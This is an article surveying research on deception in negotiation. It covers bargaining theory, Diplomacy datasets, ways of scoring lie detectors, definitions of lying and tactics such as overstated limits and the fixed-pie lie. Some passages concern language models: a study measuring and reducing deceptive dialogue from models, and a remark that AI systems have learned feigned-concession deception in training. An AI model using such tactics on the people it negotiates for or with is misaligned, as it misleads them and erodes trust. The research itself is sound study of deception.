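# Deception and Non-Cooperative Strategy in Negotiation Dialogue

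## Bargaining games, private information and how detectors are scored

Deception in negotiation is an attempt by one party to make another believe something the deceiver holds to be false. A seller may invent a rival buyer, or an ally may promise troops it does not intend to send. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study it alongside non-cooperative strategy more broadly, in which a negotiator withholds or falsifies preferences and insists on one position to force concessions. Outsiders can rarely check what a party to a real negotiation privately wanted or knew, so much of the evidence comes from games and staged bargaining tasks, where researchers can set or record the private facts, keep a transcript and note who got what.

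### Private limits and cheap talk

In the simplest bargain, one seller and one buyer negotiate only over price. Each has a reservation value, the worst deal they would accept. It depends on what they could get elsewhere, which negotiation scholars call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. If the owner of a used bicycle can get $60 for it from a dealer, and the buyer can find a similar one for $100, any price between $60 and $100 leaves both better off than no deal. This range is called the zone of possible agreement. Within it, each dollar off the price is a gain for the buyer and an equal loss for the seller. Neither knows the other's limit, so either can gain by misrepresenting their own. For example, if the seller convinces the buyer that the dealer offered $90, the seller can hold out for more than $90.

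Private limits can also prevent deals that would have helped both sides. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies one buyer and one seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. It proves that if the two ranges of possible valuations overlap, no voluntary bargaining procedure can produce a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. The result covers every kind of haggling because of an argument called the revelation principle. Whatever the procedure, a broker could ask both parties for their true valuations in confidence, play the strategies that rational parties would have used, and reach the same outcome. The proof therefore needs to examine only procedures in which each party does best by being honest. Such procedures must give each party a large enough share of the gain to remove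 any reason to misreport their valuation, and the two shares together come to more than the trade creates.

In their worked example of this loss, both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Buyer and seller name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, the sale goes through at the average of the two. In equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone, a seller with valuation *v* asks for ⅔*v* + ¼ and a buyer with valuation *v* offers ⅔*v* + 1/12. If the seller values the object at 0.4 and the buyer values it at 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so the sale fails even though it would have created a gain of 0.2. Trade happens only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least ¼. As a result, 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, and they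 account for about 16% of the total possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules would produce a larger gain here on average.

In that game the parties only name prices, but real negotiators also talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) asked when a listener should believe a statement that doesn't directly affect either side's payoff. Their example is a company that must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If she would be happiest in the job that fits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she would always claim high ability, so her claim carries no information. The company then relies on its prior guess and gives her the undemanding job, so she loses out even when she is able and telling the truth.

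In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a case between these extremes. If Sally wants to seem somewhat more capable than she is, but not so capable that she gets a job she cannot handle, precise claims are worthless because she would exaggerate all of them. Vague claims can still be informative, because when the company distinguishes only a few broad levels of ability, claiming the next level up may be a bigger exaggeration than she wants. The more closely the two sides' interests agree, the more precise the claims can be.

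Bargaining usually belongs in this middle ground. The bicycle's owner wants the buyer to overestimate the $60 limit, but would lose the sale by claiming a limit so high that the buyer leaves. On this theory, some of what negotiators tell each other should carry information, and the rest should be noise that a sensible listener discounts.

Farrell and Rabin remarked that people seem to lie less, and to doubt each other less, than game theory suggests they should. They pointed to a 1995 experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman in which bargainers who could talk captured more of the available gains than the maximum Myerson and Satterthwaite had calculated for rational parties. Farrell and Rabin took this to mean that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. The incentive to deceive is thus a poor guide to how often people deceive, so that frequency has to be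 measured.

### Several issues at once

A price negotiation is distributive because one party's gain is the other's loss. Most negotiations cover several issues, such as pay, hours and holidays in a labour contract, and the parties seldom rank them alike. Bargaining is integrative when the parties can each give way on issues that matter less to them in return for gains on issues that matter more.

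Two people, A and B, must divide two packs of food and two packs of water. A values each food pack at 5 points and each water pack at 3, while B values food at 3 and water at 5. The table lists every possible division. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

| A receives | A's points | B's points | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
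| nothing | 0 | 16 | yes |
| 1 water | 3 | 11 | no |
| 1 food | 5 | 13 | yes |
| 2 water | 6 | 6 | no |
| 1 food, 1 water | 8 | 8 | no |
| 2 food | 10 | 10 | yes |
| 1 food, 2 water | 11 | 3 | no |
| 2 food, 1 water | 13 | 5 | yes |
| 2 food, 2 water | 16 | 0 | yes |

Splitting each kind of item evenly looks fair and gives each person 8 points. If A takes all the food and B takes all the water, each gets 10. They can find that trade reliably only if they learn each other's preferences, so a person who hides or lies about their own may leave both of them 2 points worse off. If they trade the wrong way, with A taking the water and B the food, each gets 6.

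Negotiators who are honest about their preferences still have a motive to deceive about their limits. Suppose A and B can each walk away with 5 points. If B believes that A has an outside offer worth 11, the only division that still seems to satisfy both gives A 13 points and B 5. A therefore gains 3 points by lying about the offer, and B loses 5. The negotiation literature calls the tension between enlarging the total and claiming a larger share of it the negotiator's dilemma. Petukhova, Bunt and Malchanau (2017), in *Computing negotiation update semantics in multi-issue bargaining dialogues*, describe two corresponding phases of talk, creating value and claiming it. They observed that novices mostly bargain one issue at a time. Negotiators who reveal all their preferences early have a better chance of a Pareto-optimal deal, since both sides can then search the whole range of trades.

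Many people never look for such trades because they assume that the other side wants the same things they do, an assumption psychologists call the fixed-pie bias. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) uses a bargaining task in which this bias can lower players' scores. Pairs of crowdworkers played neighbours at a campsite and divided three packages each of food, water and firewood. The researchers gave each player a random private ranking of the items, in which each package of the top item was worth 5 points, the middle item 4 and the bottom item 3. Players earned a small cash bonus per point, and if either walked away, both received the equivalent of 5 points. The dataset contains 1,030 dialogues and the players' rankings.

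One of the published dialogues shows how researchers can use that record. The second player ranked water last and had written beforehand, "We don't drink water that often." In the conversation, the same player told the partner that water was "a little important to us too". The partner got all three water packages and one food package, worth 19 points, while the second player took the rest, worth 22. The remark about water was arguably a small exaggeration made to win a concession, though it was not quite false, since each water package was worth 3 points to the speaker. A researcher could not make this comparison in a negotiation over the price of a sofa, where nobody has assigned the parties their values.

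Extra issues also change the theory. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extended the work of Myerson and Satterthwaite to two parties who bargain over two assets and can pay each other. Each party privately knows how much it values each asset alone and the two together. When the assets differ, fully efficient trade is sometimes possible, depending on who owns what at the start. If the assets are complements, worth more together than separately, trade can be efficient when each party owns one, because each will pay more to complete the pair than the other needs to part with a single asset. If one party already owns both complements, fully efficient trade is again impossible. With substitutes, which are worth less together than separately, the pattern reverses, and trade may be efficient when one party owns both.

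These results concern the best rules anyone could design, and they are of little use for predicting how well two people will do in an unstructured chat. They are evidence that private information doesn't always make the parties miss good deals. How much the parties can gain by misleading each other depends on the bargain, so a rate of lying found in one task may not carry over to another.

### The game of Diplomacy

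Much of the research on lies and betrayal uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Before every turn the players talk, mostly in private. Calhamer, the game's inventor, explained in *Introduction to Diplomacy* (1975) that they may say anything they like and "nothing said is binding". They then write orders for their armies and fleets in secret and reveal them all at once, so a player discovers a broken promise only after committing to a move. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which sustains one unit, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the only element of chance is the draw that decides who plays which country. All units are equally strong, so an attacker can dislodge a lone defender only with support from another unit nearby. The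 supporting unit gives up its own move and may belong to another player. Players therefore need allies to get far, although only one player can win outright. In one of the rulebook's examples, the Russian player tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay. This blocks the German army bound for Prussia, which in turn blocks the fleet that was to take its place in Berlin.

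Players keep different kinds of information private in Diplomacy and in the campsite task. In the campsite task, the private information is the players' preferences, which the researchers assign and can consult afterwards. In Diplomacy, a player's goal is public, but the others cannot see what that player intends to do next. The written orders reveal the player's final decision, but not what the player intended when making an earlier promise.

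### Scoring a lie detector

Once researchers have labelled the lies in a set of messages, they can test how well a person or program detects them. The obvious score, the share of messages judged correctly, is very misleading when lies are rare. If 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, a base rate of 5%, a detector that labels every message truthful is right 95% of the time but finds none of the lies.

Researchers therefore report recall, the share of all lies that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged messages that are lies. Suppose a detector judges 70% of lies and 70% of truths correctly. It flags 35 of the 50 lies, so its recall is 70%. It also wrongly flags 30% of the 950 truthful messages, or 285. Only 35 of its 320 flags are right, so its precision is 11%. A player who acted on every flag would wrongly suspect about eight truthful messages for each lie caught.

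Precision is low because truths outnumber lies by 19 to 1, not because the detector has become worse at telling them apart. With 500 lies among the 1,000 messages, the same detector would flag 350 lies and 150 truths, for a precision of 70%. To reach even 50% precision at the original base rate while still catching 35 lies, it could raise at most 35 false alarms, so it would have to judge more than 96% of the truthful messages correctly.

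A single number often stands in for both figures. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a detector cannot score high by flagging everything or by flagging only the one case it is surest of. Lie F1 is this mean computed for the lies alone. In the example, it is 0.19. Flagging every message would score about 0.10, and flagging none would score zero.

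The base rates in Diplomacy data are close to the one in the example. The University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* dataset contains 17,289 messages from 12 games, labeled by the players themselves. *PU-Lie* (2025), a paper on automatic detection in these games, puts the share of deceptive messages at about 4.5% and treats that scarcity as the main difficulty. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) focuses on a narrower category, lies tied to a deceptive move in the game, which make up less than 1.7% of all messages. At that rate, the 70% detector would have a precision of roughly 4%.

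The choice of test messages matters just as much. *Should I Trust You?* evaluates detectors on a sample of 1,000 messages, 80 of which (8%) are lies. The same 70% detector would get a lie F1 of about 0.27 on that sample and about 0.17 on messages with the 4.5% rate. Two published F1 scores are therefore comparable only if the detectors were tested on similar proportions of lies and the researchers meant the same thing by a lie.

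## What counts as a lie in a negotiation, and how datasets label it

### Lies, omissions and misleading truths

No definition of lying is universally accepted. The most widely accepted one, given by James Mahon in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that to lie is to make a statement that one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. This definition depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The prisoner has lied under this definition, even though the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery. A seller who repeats a false mileage figure in good faith has not lied, because the seller believes the figure is correct.

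Some philosophers would loosen the condition about belief. Thomas Carson argues that a speaker can lie without believing that the statement is false, as long as the speaker does not believe that it is true. A seller who says a bicycle has never been in an accident, with no idea whether it has, would meet Carson's condition but not the traditional one.

A lie is still a lie if the listener sees through it, but "deceive" usually implies that the listener was fooled. The economist Joel Sobel makes the same distinction in *Lying and deception in games* (2020), where a lie depends on what the speaker believes and deception depends on whether the audience ends up with a false belief. Negotiation transcripts rarely show what the listener believed, which is a practical reason to count failed attempts as deception too.

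People can also deceive without lying. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2014), in *Artful Paltering*, imagine a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate, Claire, and wants her to think she has competition. The recruiter could lie and tell her that five qualified people could fill the position. If Claire asks about other candidates, the recruiter could change the subject and leave any false impression uncorrected, which is deception by omission. Or the recruiter could tell her, truthfully, that more than 100 people applied. This is paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

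Some definitions of lying include these. The psychologist Paul Ekman counts withholding information with intent to deceive as a lie, and the philosopher Sissela Bok counts any intentionally deceptive message that someone states, which would include a palter. Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *Paltering*, define lying more narrowly. They require a harmful effect as well as deceptive intent and an inaccurate message, so a false claim that hurts nobody would not be a lie.

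Philosophers disagree about whether staying silent can be deceptive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that one can deceive people by keeping a true belief from them. Critics reply that being ignorant is different from being mistaken. Suppose a seller doesn't mention a car's faulty transmission, which is Rogers and colleagues' example of omission. A buyer who has never thought about the transmission is ignorant of the fault, while one who assumes the transmission works is mistaken, and the seller's silence leaves that mistake uncorrected.

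A promise is a lie if the negotiator already plans to break it when making it. A negotiator who means a promise but later changes their mind has broken it without lying, though a false excuse afterwards would be a lie. A betrayal, meaning a hostile act against an ally who still expects cooperation, need not involve any false statement.

### Bluffs that everyone expects

A bluffing negotiator pretends to have more strength or resolve than they do, for example by calling an offer final when it isn't. Albert Carr defended the practice in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1968). He argued that common business practices break the rules of ordinary morality, that most business people accept them, and that anyone who refuses to use them is at a serious disadvantage. He concluded that they are legitimate because business has "the impersonal character of a game" (quoted in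 *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*) and poker players do not think worse of each other for bluffing. *A Critique of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”* (Kirkpatrick, 2002) summarises the argument as also covering not telling the whole truth.

Bluffing can be permissible and still be dishonest, but several philosophers have tried to show that an expected bluff is not a lie at all. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that a lie must violate the listener's right to judge freely, and that people who consent to hear untruths have given up that right. Carson reaches a similar conclusion by holding that a liar must warrant, or vouch for, the truth of the statement. He imagines two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and know that the other does too. When one of them says "That is the highest I can go", neither takes it as a guarantee, so on Carson's account it is not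 a lie. Under the traditional definition, it may not be a lie either, since a speaker who expects disbelief can hardly intend to be believed.

Roy Sorensen disagrees. He defines lying as simply asserting what one does not believe, so he counts the negotiator's remark as a bald-faced lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a possible answer: the remark may work like a servant's "Madam is not at home", a conventional phrase that communicates nothing false to a listener who knows the convention. But the entry also objects that Carson's definition seems to have the same consequence he criticized in Chisholm and Feehan's, that a notoriously dishonest person could not lie to people who distrust them. Grotius's critics complain that his approach is morally lax because it excuses false statements by declining to call them lies.

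Carr's argument also assumes that everyone knows the rules, which may not be true. The Theology of Work Project accepts that they do in some familiar cases, but finds this less clear when the entrepreneur Philippe Kahn bluffed a salesperson from *Byte* magazine. Even experts expect bluffing only about some subjects. Rogers and colleagues note that negotiators almost expect lies about walk-away points, which nobody can disprove, whereas a lie about a material fact can amount to fraud. Carr's argument is therefore a better defense of a buyer who understates a budget than of a seller who invents a service history.

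A negotiator can also know that bluffs are common without knowing whether a particular statement is one. Poker players know that opponents bluff, but a bluff wins money only when an opponent takes it for a strong hand. Similarly, a false "final offer" gains nothing if the other side ignores it completely, so the claim that no one is deceived is most convincing for the bluffs that gain the least.

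### How researchers label deception

Dataset builders cannot observe beliefs and intentions, so they record a substitute. The closest substitute for the speaker's belief is the speaker's own report on each message, as in the University of Maryland's Diplomacy games. The instructions for those games explained that a liar typically says something they know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener.

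A sender's mark still depends on what the sender considers a lie. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 65 executives, and 80% considered their own paltering honest, so people like them would probably leave it unmarked. Other players may mark too much. *Should I Trust You?* sorted the Maryland lies by keyword and placed 24 under "withholding information". Keywords are a crude guide, but this suggests that some players marked omissions. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) deliberately used a wider rule for the 24 more games it collected. Players could also mark broken commitments, hedging about alliances and anything else that felt deceptive.

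A second approach ignores what players say and looks for attacks on allies. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) looked for pairs of Diplomacy players who had helped each other repeatedly over at least three seasons of the game, and called it a betrayal if the friendship ended with at least two hostile acts. This rule doesn't require players to admit deception, and it counts betrayals by players who never said anything false. But it also counts attacks by allies who openly announced the break beforehand, and it excludes lies between players who were never friends.

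Researchers can also compare promises with actions. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded a broken commitment whenever a player agreed to make a move but left it out of their final orders. Suppose Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark instead to defend against France, without telling England. If Germany was sincere when it agreed, it hasn't lied under the traditional definition, but Wongkamjan and colleagues still count this as deception because England may act on the outdated promise. The method also misses vague promises, as in their example of Italy deceiving Turkey by agreeing to an alliance without naming a move that a program could check. The program made errors on specific promises too. In a check of about 4,800 messages, its precision was 0.51 and its recall 0.71.

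In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, the rules secretly make a few players werewolves, who must pass as villagers while the group debates whom to eliminate. *Should I Trust You?* cites a 2010 study by Chittaranjan and Hung that tried to detect these deceptive roles. Each player's role is certain, but it doesn't establish whether a particular remark is deceptive. If researchers label messages by role, they will mark a werewolf's accurate account of the last vote as deceptive and a villager's lie as honest.

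The most direct test for misrepresented preferences is to compare a player's statements with their assigned private values, as in the campsite task. This test cannot check an invented story about a sick child, because the assigned values cover only the player's preferences. It also cannot distinguish a lie from a memory error, and a vague phrase such as "a little important" may not correspond to a clear value.

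The remaining option is to have the recipient, an outside annotator or a language model judge the messages. A judge can consider the overall impression and so may notice a palter, but has to guess the sender's intent. The results depend heavily on the judge. The language model in *Should I Trust You?* flagged 45.5% of the test messages as deceptive, though senders had marked only 8% as lies.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had a language model judge simulated conversations in several ways. Given the true facts, it decided whether each message was deceptive, rated how deceptive it was, and decided whether it contained false information. They also used a model to estimate what the listener believed before and after the conversation. Their preferred measure, belief misalignment, is

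misalignment = (final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth) / number of messages by the speaker

Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. If the seller falsely claims that it has one and the buyer's estimate rises to 90%, the message has a misalignment of 0.4. If the seller admits that there is no garage and the estimate falls to 10%, the misalignment is −0.4. An older measure, deceptive regret, uses only the size of the change and gives 0.4 both times, so it counts the honest admission as deception. Neither measure detects silence. If the buyer is already 90% sure there is a garage and the seller does not correct them, the estimate does not change, so both measures give 0.

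### Six hard cases

The table applies these methods to six cases:

- **Changed mind:** Germany sincerely promises to move to Sweden, then changes plans.
- **Misleading truth:** The recruiter tells Claire how many people applied.
- **Silence:** The car seller doesn't mention the faulty transmission.
- **Feigned preference:** A camper who mainly wants firewood claims to need water most, planning to trade it away later.
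- **Expected bluff:** A buyer names a false maximum price to a seller who expects exactly that.
- **Disbelieved lie:** A Diplomacy player promises support without meaning to send it, and the ally doesn't believe the promise.

Some cases come from settings where a method would not normally apply. For these, the verdict is the one the method would give for a similar case in its own setting.

| Method | Changed mind | Misleading truth | Silence | Feigned preference | Expected bluff | Disbelieved lie |
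|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional definition of a lie | no | no | no | yes | disputed | yes |
| Sender's mark | no | up to sender | rarely | yes | up to sender | yes |
| Attack on an ally | if attack follows | if attack follows | if attack follows | if attack follows | if attack follows | if attack follows |
| Promise against orders | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Assigned role | by role | by role | by role | by role | by role | by role |
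| Stated against real value | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge who knows the facts | up to judge | up to judge | up to judge | yes | up to judge | yes |
| Change in listener's belief | no | yes | no | if believed | no | no |

The "yes" answers for the sender's mark and the judge assume that the sender is candid and the judge is competent. Small changes to a case can also change the answer. If the camper keeps asking for water without claiming to need it, there is no false statement to mark or compare with the assigned values, although the partner may be just as misled.

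### Why the rates differ

These methods count different things. A sender's mark labels a message, a betrayal labels a relationship, and a role labels a player. If two of eight Werewolf players are werewolves, 25% of the players count as deceptive because the game assigned them that role, so the figure doesn't measure how readily people lie. In Diplomacy, one betrayal may follow a dozen false messages or none.

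Even within the same games, the rate of lying depends on how lies are counted. In the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues collected, human players sent each other 2,276 messages. Senders marked 45 of these as lies (2.0%), recipients suspected 162 (7.1%), and the program found 35 broken commitments (1.5%). Recipients suspected only five of the 45 messages that senders marked as lies.

The choice of label can also reverse a comparison. The same people sent 5,151 messages to Cicero, an AI system built by Meta, while playing against it. They marked 5.3% of these as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to humans, but the program found broken commitments in only 1.2%, compared with 1.5% between humans. The difference in broken commitments is small and the program makes errors, so this is weak evidence that people kept their word more often with Cicero. It does show that a higher rate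 of marked lies can occur without a higher rate of broken commitments. The published lie rates, 3.7% towards Cicero and 0.6% towards humans, make the relative difference look larger because Wongkamjan and colleagues divided both counts by all the messages that humans sent.

Abdulhai and colleagues found a similar reversal across four tasks. In Deal or No Deal, where two language models divide a set of items, the judge found false information in about 40% of the speaker's messages, the highest share of any task. The share was lowest, at about 17%, in a task where a model asked for charitable donations. For belief misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the order was reversed, with the charity appeals scoring highest, at 0.51, and Deal or No Deal lowest, at 0.36. Evidently, a speaker who says more false things does not always mislead the listener more.

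Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness so that each measure could be compared with human judgement. Belief misalignment correlated most strongly with their ratings, at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the count of false statements. The ranking is tentative because the sample of dialogues was small, but it suggests that when people judge how deceptive a conversation is, they consider what the listener ends up believing, which the traditional definition of a lie leaves out.

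## Lying about preferences and limits

Some lies are especially useful in bargaining. A seller who would accept $60 for a bicycle can claim a minimum of $85, and can invent a rival buyer to make that minimum believable. When the parties are bargaining over several issues, either can also pretend to want something, then give it up in exchange for a concession.

### Overstated limits

Lying about a limit can win a better price, but it can also prevent a sale. Suppose a seller who would accept $60 insists on at least $85, and a buyer who would pay $100 claims to have only $80. They may fail to reach a deal, even though any price between $60 and $100 would have suited both.

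Professional rules tolerate some lying about preferences and limits. The American Bar Association's code of conduct prohibits lawyers from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but Gratch, Nazari and Johnson point out in *The Misrepresentation Game* that it does not count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts.

Early laboratory studies of deceptive bargaining generally recorded only whether a negotiator had deceived. *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception* (Schweitzer et al., 2005) introduced a way to also measure the size of the deception. Size matters when negotiators lie about their limits, because a seller who overstates their minimum price by $2 does less harm than one who overstates it by $30.

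A bargaining task called the Game of Nines makes the size of a lie easy to measure. In *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills* (Stevens et al., 2018), 21 people, mostly students, played 72 rounds each against two computer programs. In every round, the player and the program had nine points to divide, and each had a private minimum share. The player's profit was the points received minus that minimum, so a player with a minimum of 2 who received 5 points earned 3. If they failed to agree, neither earned anything. Before making offers, both sides had to declare their minimums, truthfully or not.

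Players' true minimums ranged from 1 to 4 points and averaged 2.75. On average, players overstated their minimums by 1.17 points against a program designed to be fair and by 1.24 against an unfair one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both overstatements were more than 40% of the average true minimum.

The fair program aimed for an even split and penalized exaggeration. It could not check any single declaration, but both sides' minimums had the same average over the game, so it compared the player's average declared minimum with its own average minimum. The larger the gap, the fewer points it would concede. The unfair program lied about its own minimum and demanded as much from honest players as from dishonest ones, so exaggeration carried no such penalty against it.

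The researchers did not tell the players how the programs worked, and most players never adapted. The better-scoring half, only about ten people, did exaggerate less to the fair program, but players did not become more honest with practice. They may have found it hard to see how their lies affected the fair program, since it reacted to their average over many rounds and not to any one lie. A supplier who claims every month to be selling at cost might face this kind of check, but someone selling a single bicycle doesn't.

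### Feigned concessions

Suppose a job candidate and an employer both want a June start, which is worth 4 points to each of them. They also have to split 6 points of salary. If they are honest, they agree on June, divide the salary evenly and get 7 points each. But the candidate could claim to prefer July, then agree to June in return for all 6 points of salary.

| Deal | Candidate's points | Employer's points |
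|---|---|---|
| June, salary split evenly | 7 | 7 |
| June, candidate gets all the salary points | 10 | 4 |
| July, salary split evenly | 3 | 3 |
| July, employer keeps all the salary points | 0 | 6 |

An employer who believes the candidate may think the likely alternative is a July start with the salary split evenly, which is worth only 3 points to the employer. A deal with a June start that gives the employer 4 points then looks like an improvement. The lie leaves the total at 14 but moves 3 points from the employer to the candidate, and the employer may still think both sides made a sacrifice. The fixed-pie bias makes the claim easy to believe because it leads people to expect a conflict. The candidate's risk is that the employer agrees to July.

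O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, simulated a negotiation that included an issue on which both parties wanted the same outcome. Participants misrepresented their preference on that issue in 28% of the negotiations. They did so more often when they cared mainly about their own results, and less often when both parties had realised that their interests matched.

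Some of these negotiators claimed the opposite preference. Others waited for the other side to propose the outcome both sides wanted, then hid that they wanted it. In the job example, the employer would suggest June and the candidate would accept with apparent reluctance. O'Connor and Carnevale counted both tactics as misrepresentation, so the 28% includes cases in which nobody made a false statement about the shared issue.

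Negotiators who used this deceptive strategy got good results, but the best predictor of those results was how much they had aimed for. Ambitious people may both mislead more and demand more, so it is hard to know how much the deception itself contributed. The strategy is simple enough that AI systems have learned it in training.

Gratch and colleagues generalised the idea in 2016. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5, while she values each apple at $10 and the oranges at nothing. If both are honest, an equal deal gives her two apples and him the rest, worth $20 to each. But if she claims to like all fruit equally, he will think the basket is worth $30 to each of them and that $15 is a fair share. She can then take all three apples, worth $30 to her, and leave him the oranges. They called this the fixed-pie lie, in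 which the liar claims to have the same preferences as the other side and so hides the possibility of a better trade.

The lie can also backfire. In the earlier example of two food packs and two water packs, an honest trade gives A and B 10 points each. Suppose A prefers food but claims to prefer water, as B does, planning to trade the water away later. The obvious compromise is then for each person to take one pack of each kind, which gives both 8 points, 2 fewer than the honest trade.

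That result depends partly on the packs being indivisible. If A and B could pour the water into smaller containers, A could ask for all the food and a fifth of the water. The deal would give each side 8 points under A's false valuation, so B sees an even split. A actually gets 11.2 points and B gets 8. The total still falls, from 20 to 19.2, but A now comes out ahead.

Gratch and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the value of lying for all 14,400 combinations of preference rankings in a negotiation over five issues. When the parties could divide every issue as finely as they liked, lying improved the liar's result unless both sides really had the same ranking. When each issue had to go entirely to one side, lying sometimes gained nothing but never made the liar worse off.

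These calculations favour the liar by assuming that he knows the other side's preferences and faces an honest opponent who will accept anything that looks fair. Lying is harder for a negotiator who must first discover those preferences. Someone who pretends early on to like apples best may later learn that the other person likes them least, and must then either accept unwanted apples or admit the lie. In simulations where both sides exchanged information before one made a final offer, the fixed-pie lie did best once the liar had learned the opponent's full ranking. With an intermediate number of questions, honesty sometimes did better.

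The researchers also tested whether people would accept such an offer. They asked 75 online participants to imagine a negotiation over fruit and showed all of them the same final offer. When the partner had falsely claimed to share their preferences, 88% accepted, compared with 58% when the partner had described the true preferences and 56% when the partner had asked questions but revealed nothing. Participants rated the offer fairest when it came from the liar, and they trusted the liar about as much as the honest partner.

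The honest partner did worse because the true preferences showed how unequal the offer was. The experiment does not show that people prefer liars to honest negotiators in general, because an honest negotiator would often propose a more even deal, and the experiment did not include one. The basket of fruit was also imaginary, so the participants had nothing at stake.

One defence is to propose the reverse deal. The man can offer to take all the apples and leave the woman the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she would be just as happy with that, but in fact it is worthless to her. Similarly, the employer could offer the candidate July and keep all the salary points. The liar must then accept a terrible deal or find an excuse to refuse it.

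### Asking direct questions

A negotiator can ask about a suspected problem, but the other side may lie. Schweitzer and Croson (1999) studied this in two experiments in *Curtailing Deception*. In the first, with 80 participants, direct questions and a sense of solidarity between the negotiators both reduced deception. In the second, with 74 pairs, questions were especially effective against omissions but may have increased outright lies.

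Rogers and colleagues describe a version of the task in which a seller offers a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who did not ask directly never learned about the fault. Direct questions made sellers much more likely to disclose it, though some lied instead.

Asking questions can therefore lead to more lies but less deception. Suppose 100 sellers would all keep quiet about the hard drive's fault unless asked. If buyers ask, and 70 sellers admit the fault while 30 deny it, the number of lies rises from zero to 30, but the number of buyers unaware of the fault falls from 100 to at most 30. A study that counted only false statements would make asking questions look harmful.

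Schweitzer and Croson advised negotiators to ask more direct questions. In *Eliciting the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*, Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) tested how to word them, which they said no earlier negotiation experiment had done. A buyer could ask a general question ("What can you tell me about the hard drive?"), one that assumes there is no problem ("The hard drive works, doesn't it?"), or one that assumes there is a problem ("What problems has the hard drive had?"). In face-to-face job recruitment meetings, people disclosed more unfavourable information when asked questions that assumed a problem than when asked either of the other two kinds.

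A further experiment suggested that questions presuming a problem draw more honest answers because they make the person asking seem assertive and knowledgeable. A seller who is asked which problems the drive has had may infer that the buyer already suspects something. However, when the questions concerned uncommon behaviour, people thought worse of those who asked them so assertively.

### The liar's gain and the victim's loss

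In 2005, the economist Uri Gneezy tested whether people consider the harm a lie does. One player, the sender, privately saw two ways of dividing some money. The sender then told the receiver that one of the options would earn the receiver more, and the receiver chose an option without seeing the amounts. The versions of the game, each played by 75 pairs, differed in how much a successful lie would gain the sender and cost the receiver.

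| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Players who took the gain when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Raising the receiver's loss from $1 to $10 cut the rate of lying by about half, even though the sender's gain had not changed. When the gain also rose to $10, lying became more common than in either of the other versions. People evidently weighed their own gain against the other person's loss.

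The last column comes from a comparison described in Behnk and Reuben's *On Lies and Hard Truths* (2021). Other participants played a dictator game, in which one player chooses how to divide the money and the other has no say. Many more people took the larger share when they could do so without lying. In the second version, 42% were willing to cost someone $10 to gain an extra dollar, but only 17% were willing to do so by lying. The amounts were identical, so concern for the other person's income cannot by itself explain the difference.

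Matthias Sutter pointed out in 2009 that a sender in this game who expects to be disbelieved can tell the truth in order to mislead. If some of Gneezy's senders did this, the figures understate how many tried to deceive.

Later research on dishonesty has used much more data but hasn't settled how common dishonesty is. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, combined 565 experiments, covering 44,050 choices in sender-receiver games and three other tasks in which people can cheat for money. They found that dishonesty varied with the size of the reward and with whether someone else bore the cost. The research blog Data Colada objected that even experiments in which people privately flip a coin and report the result differ too much for a meaningful comparison or average. That criticism concerned only a small part of the analysis, but it is still a good reason not to apply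 an average from these tasks to bargaining, where people can haggle, ask questions and walk away.

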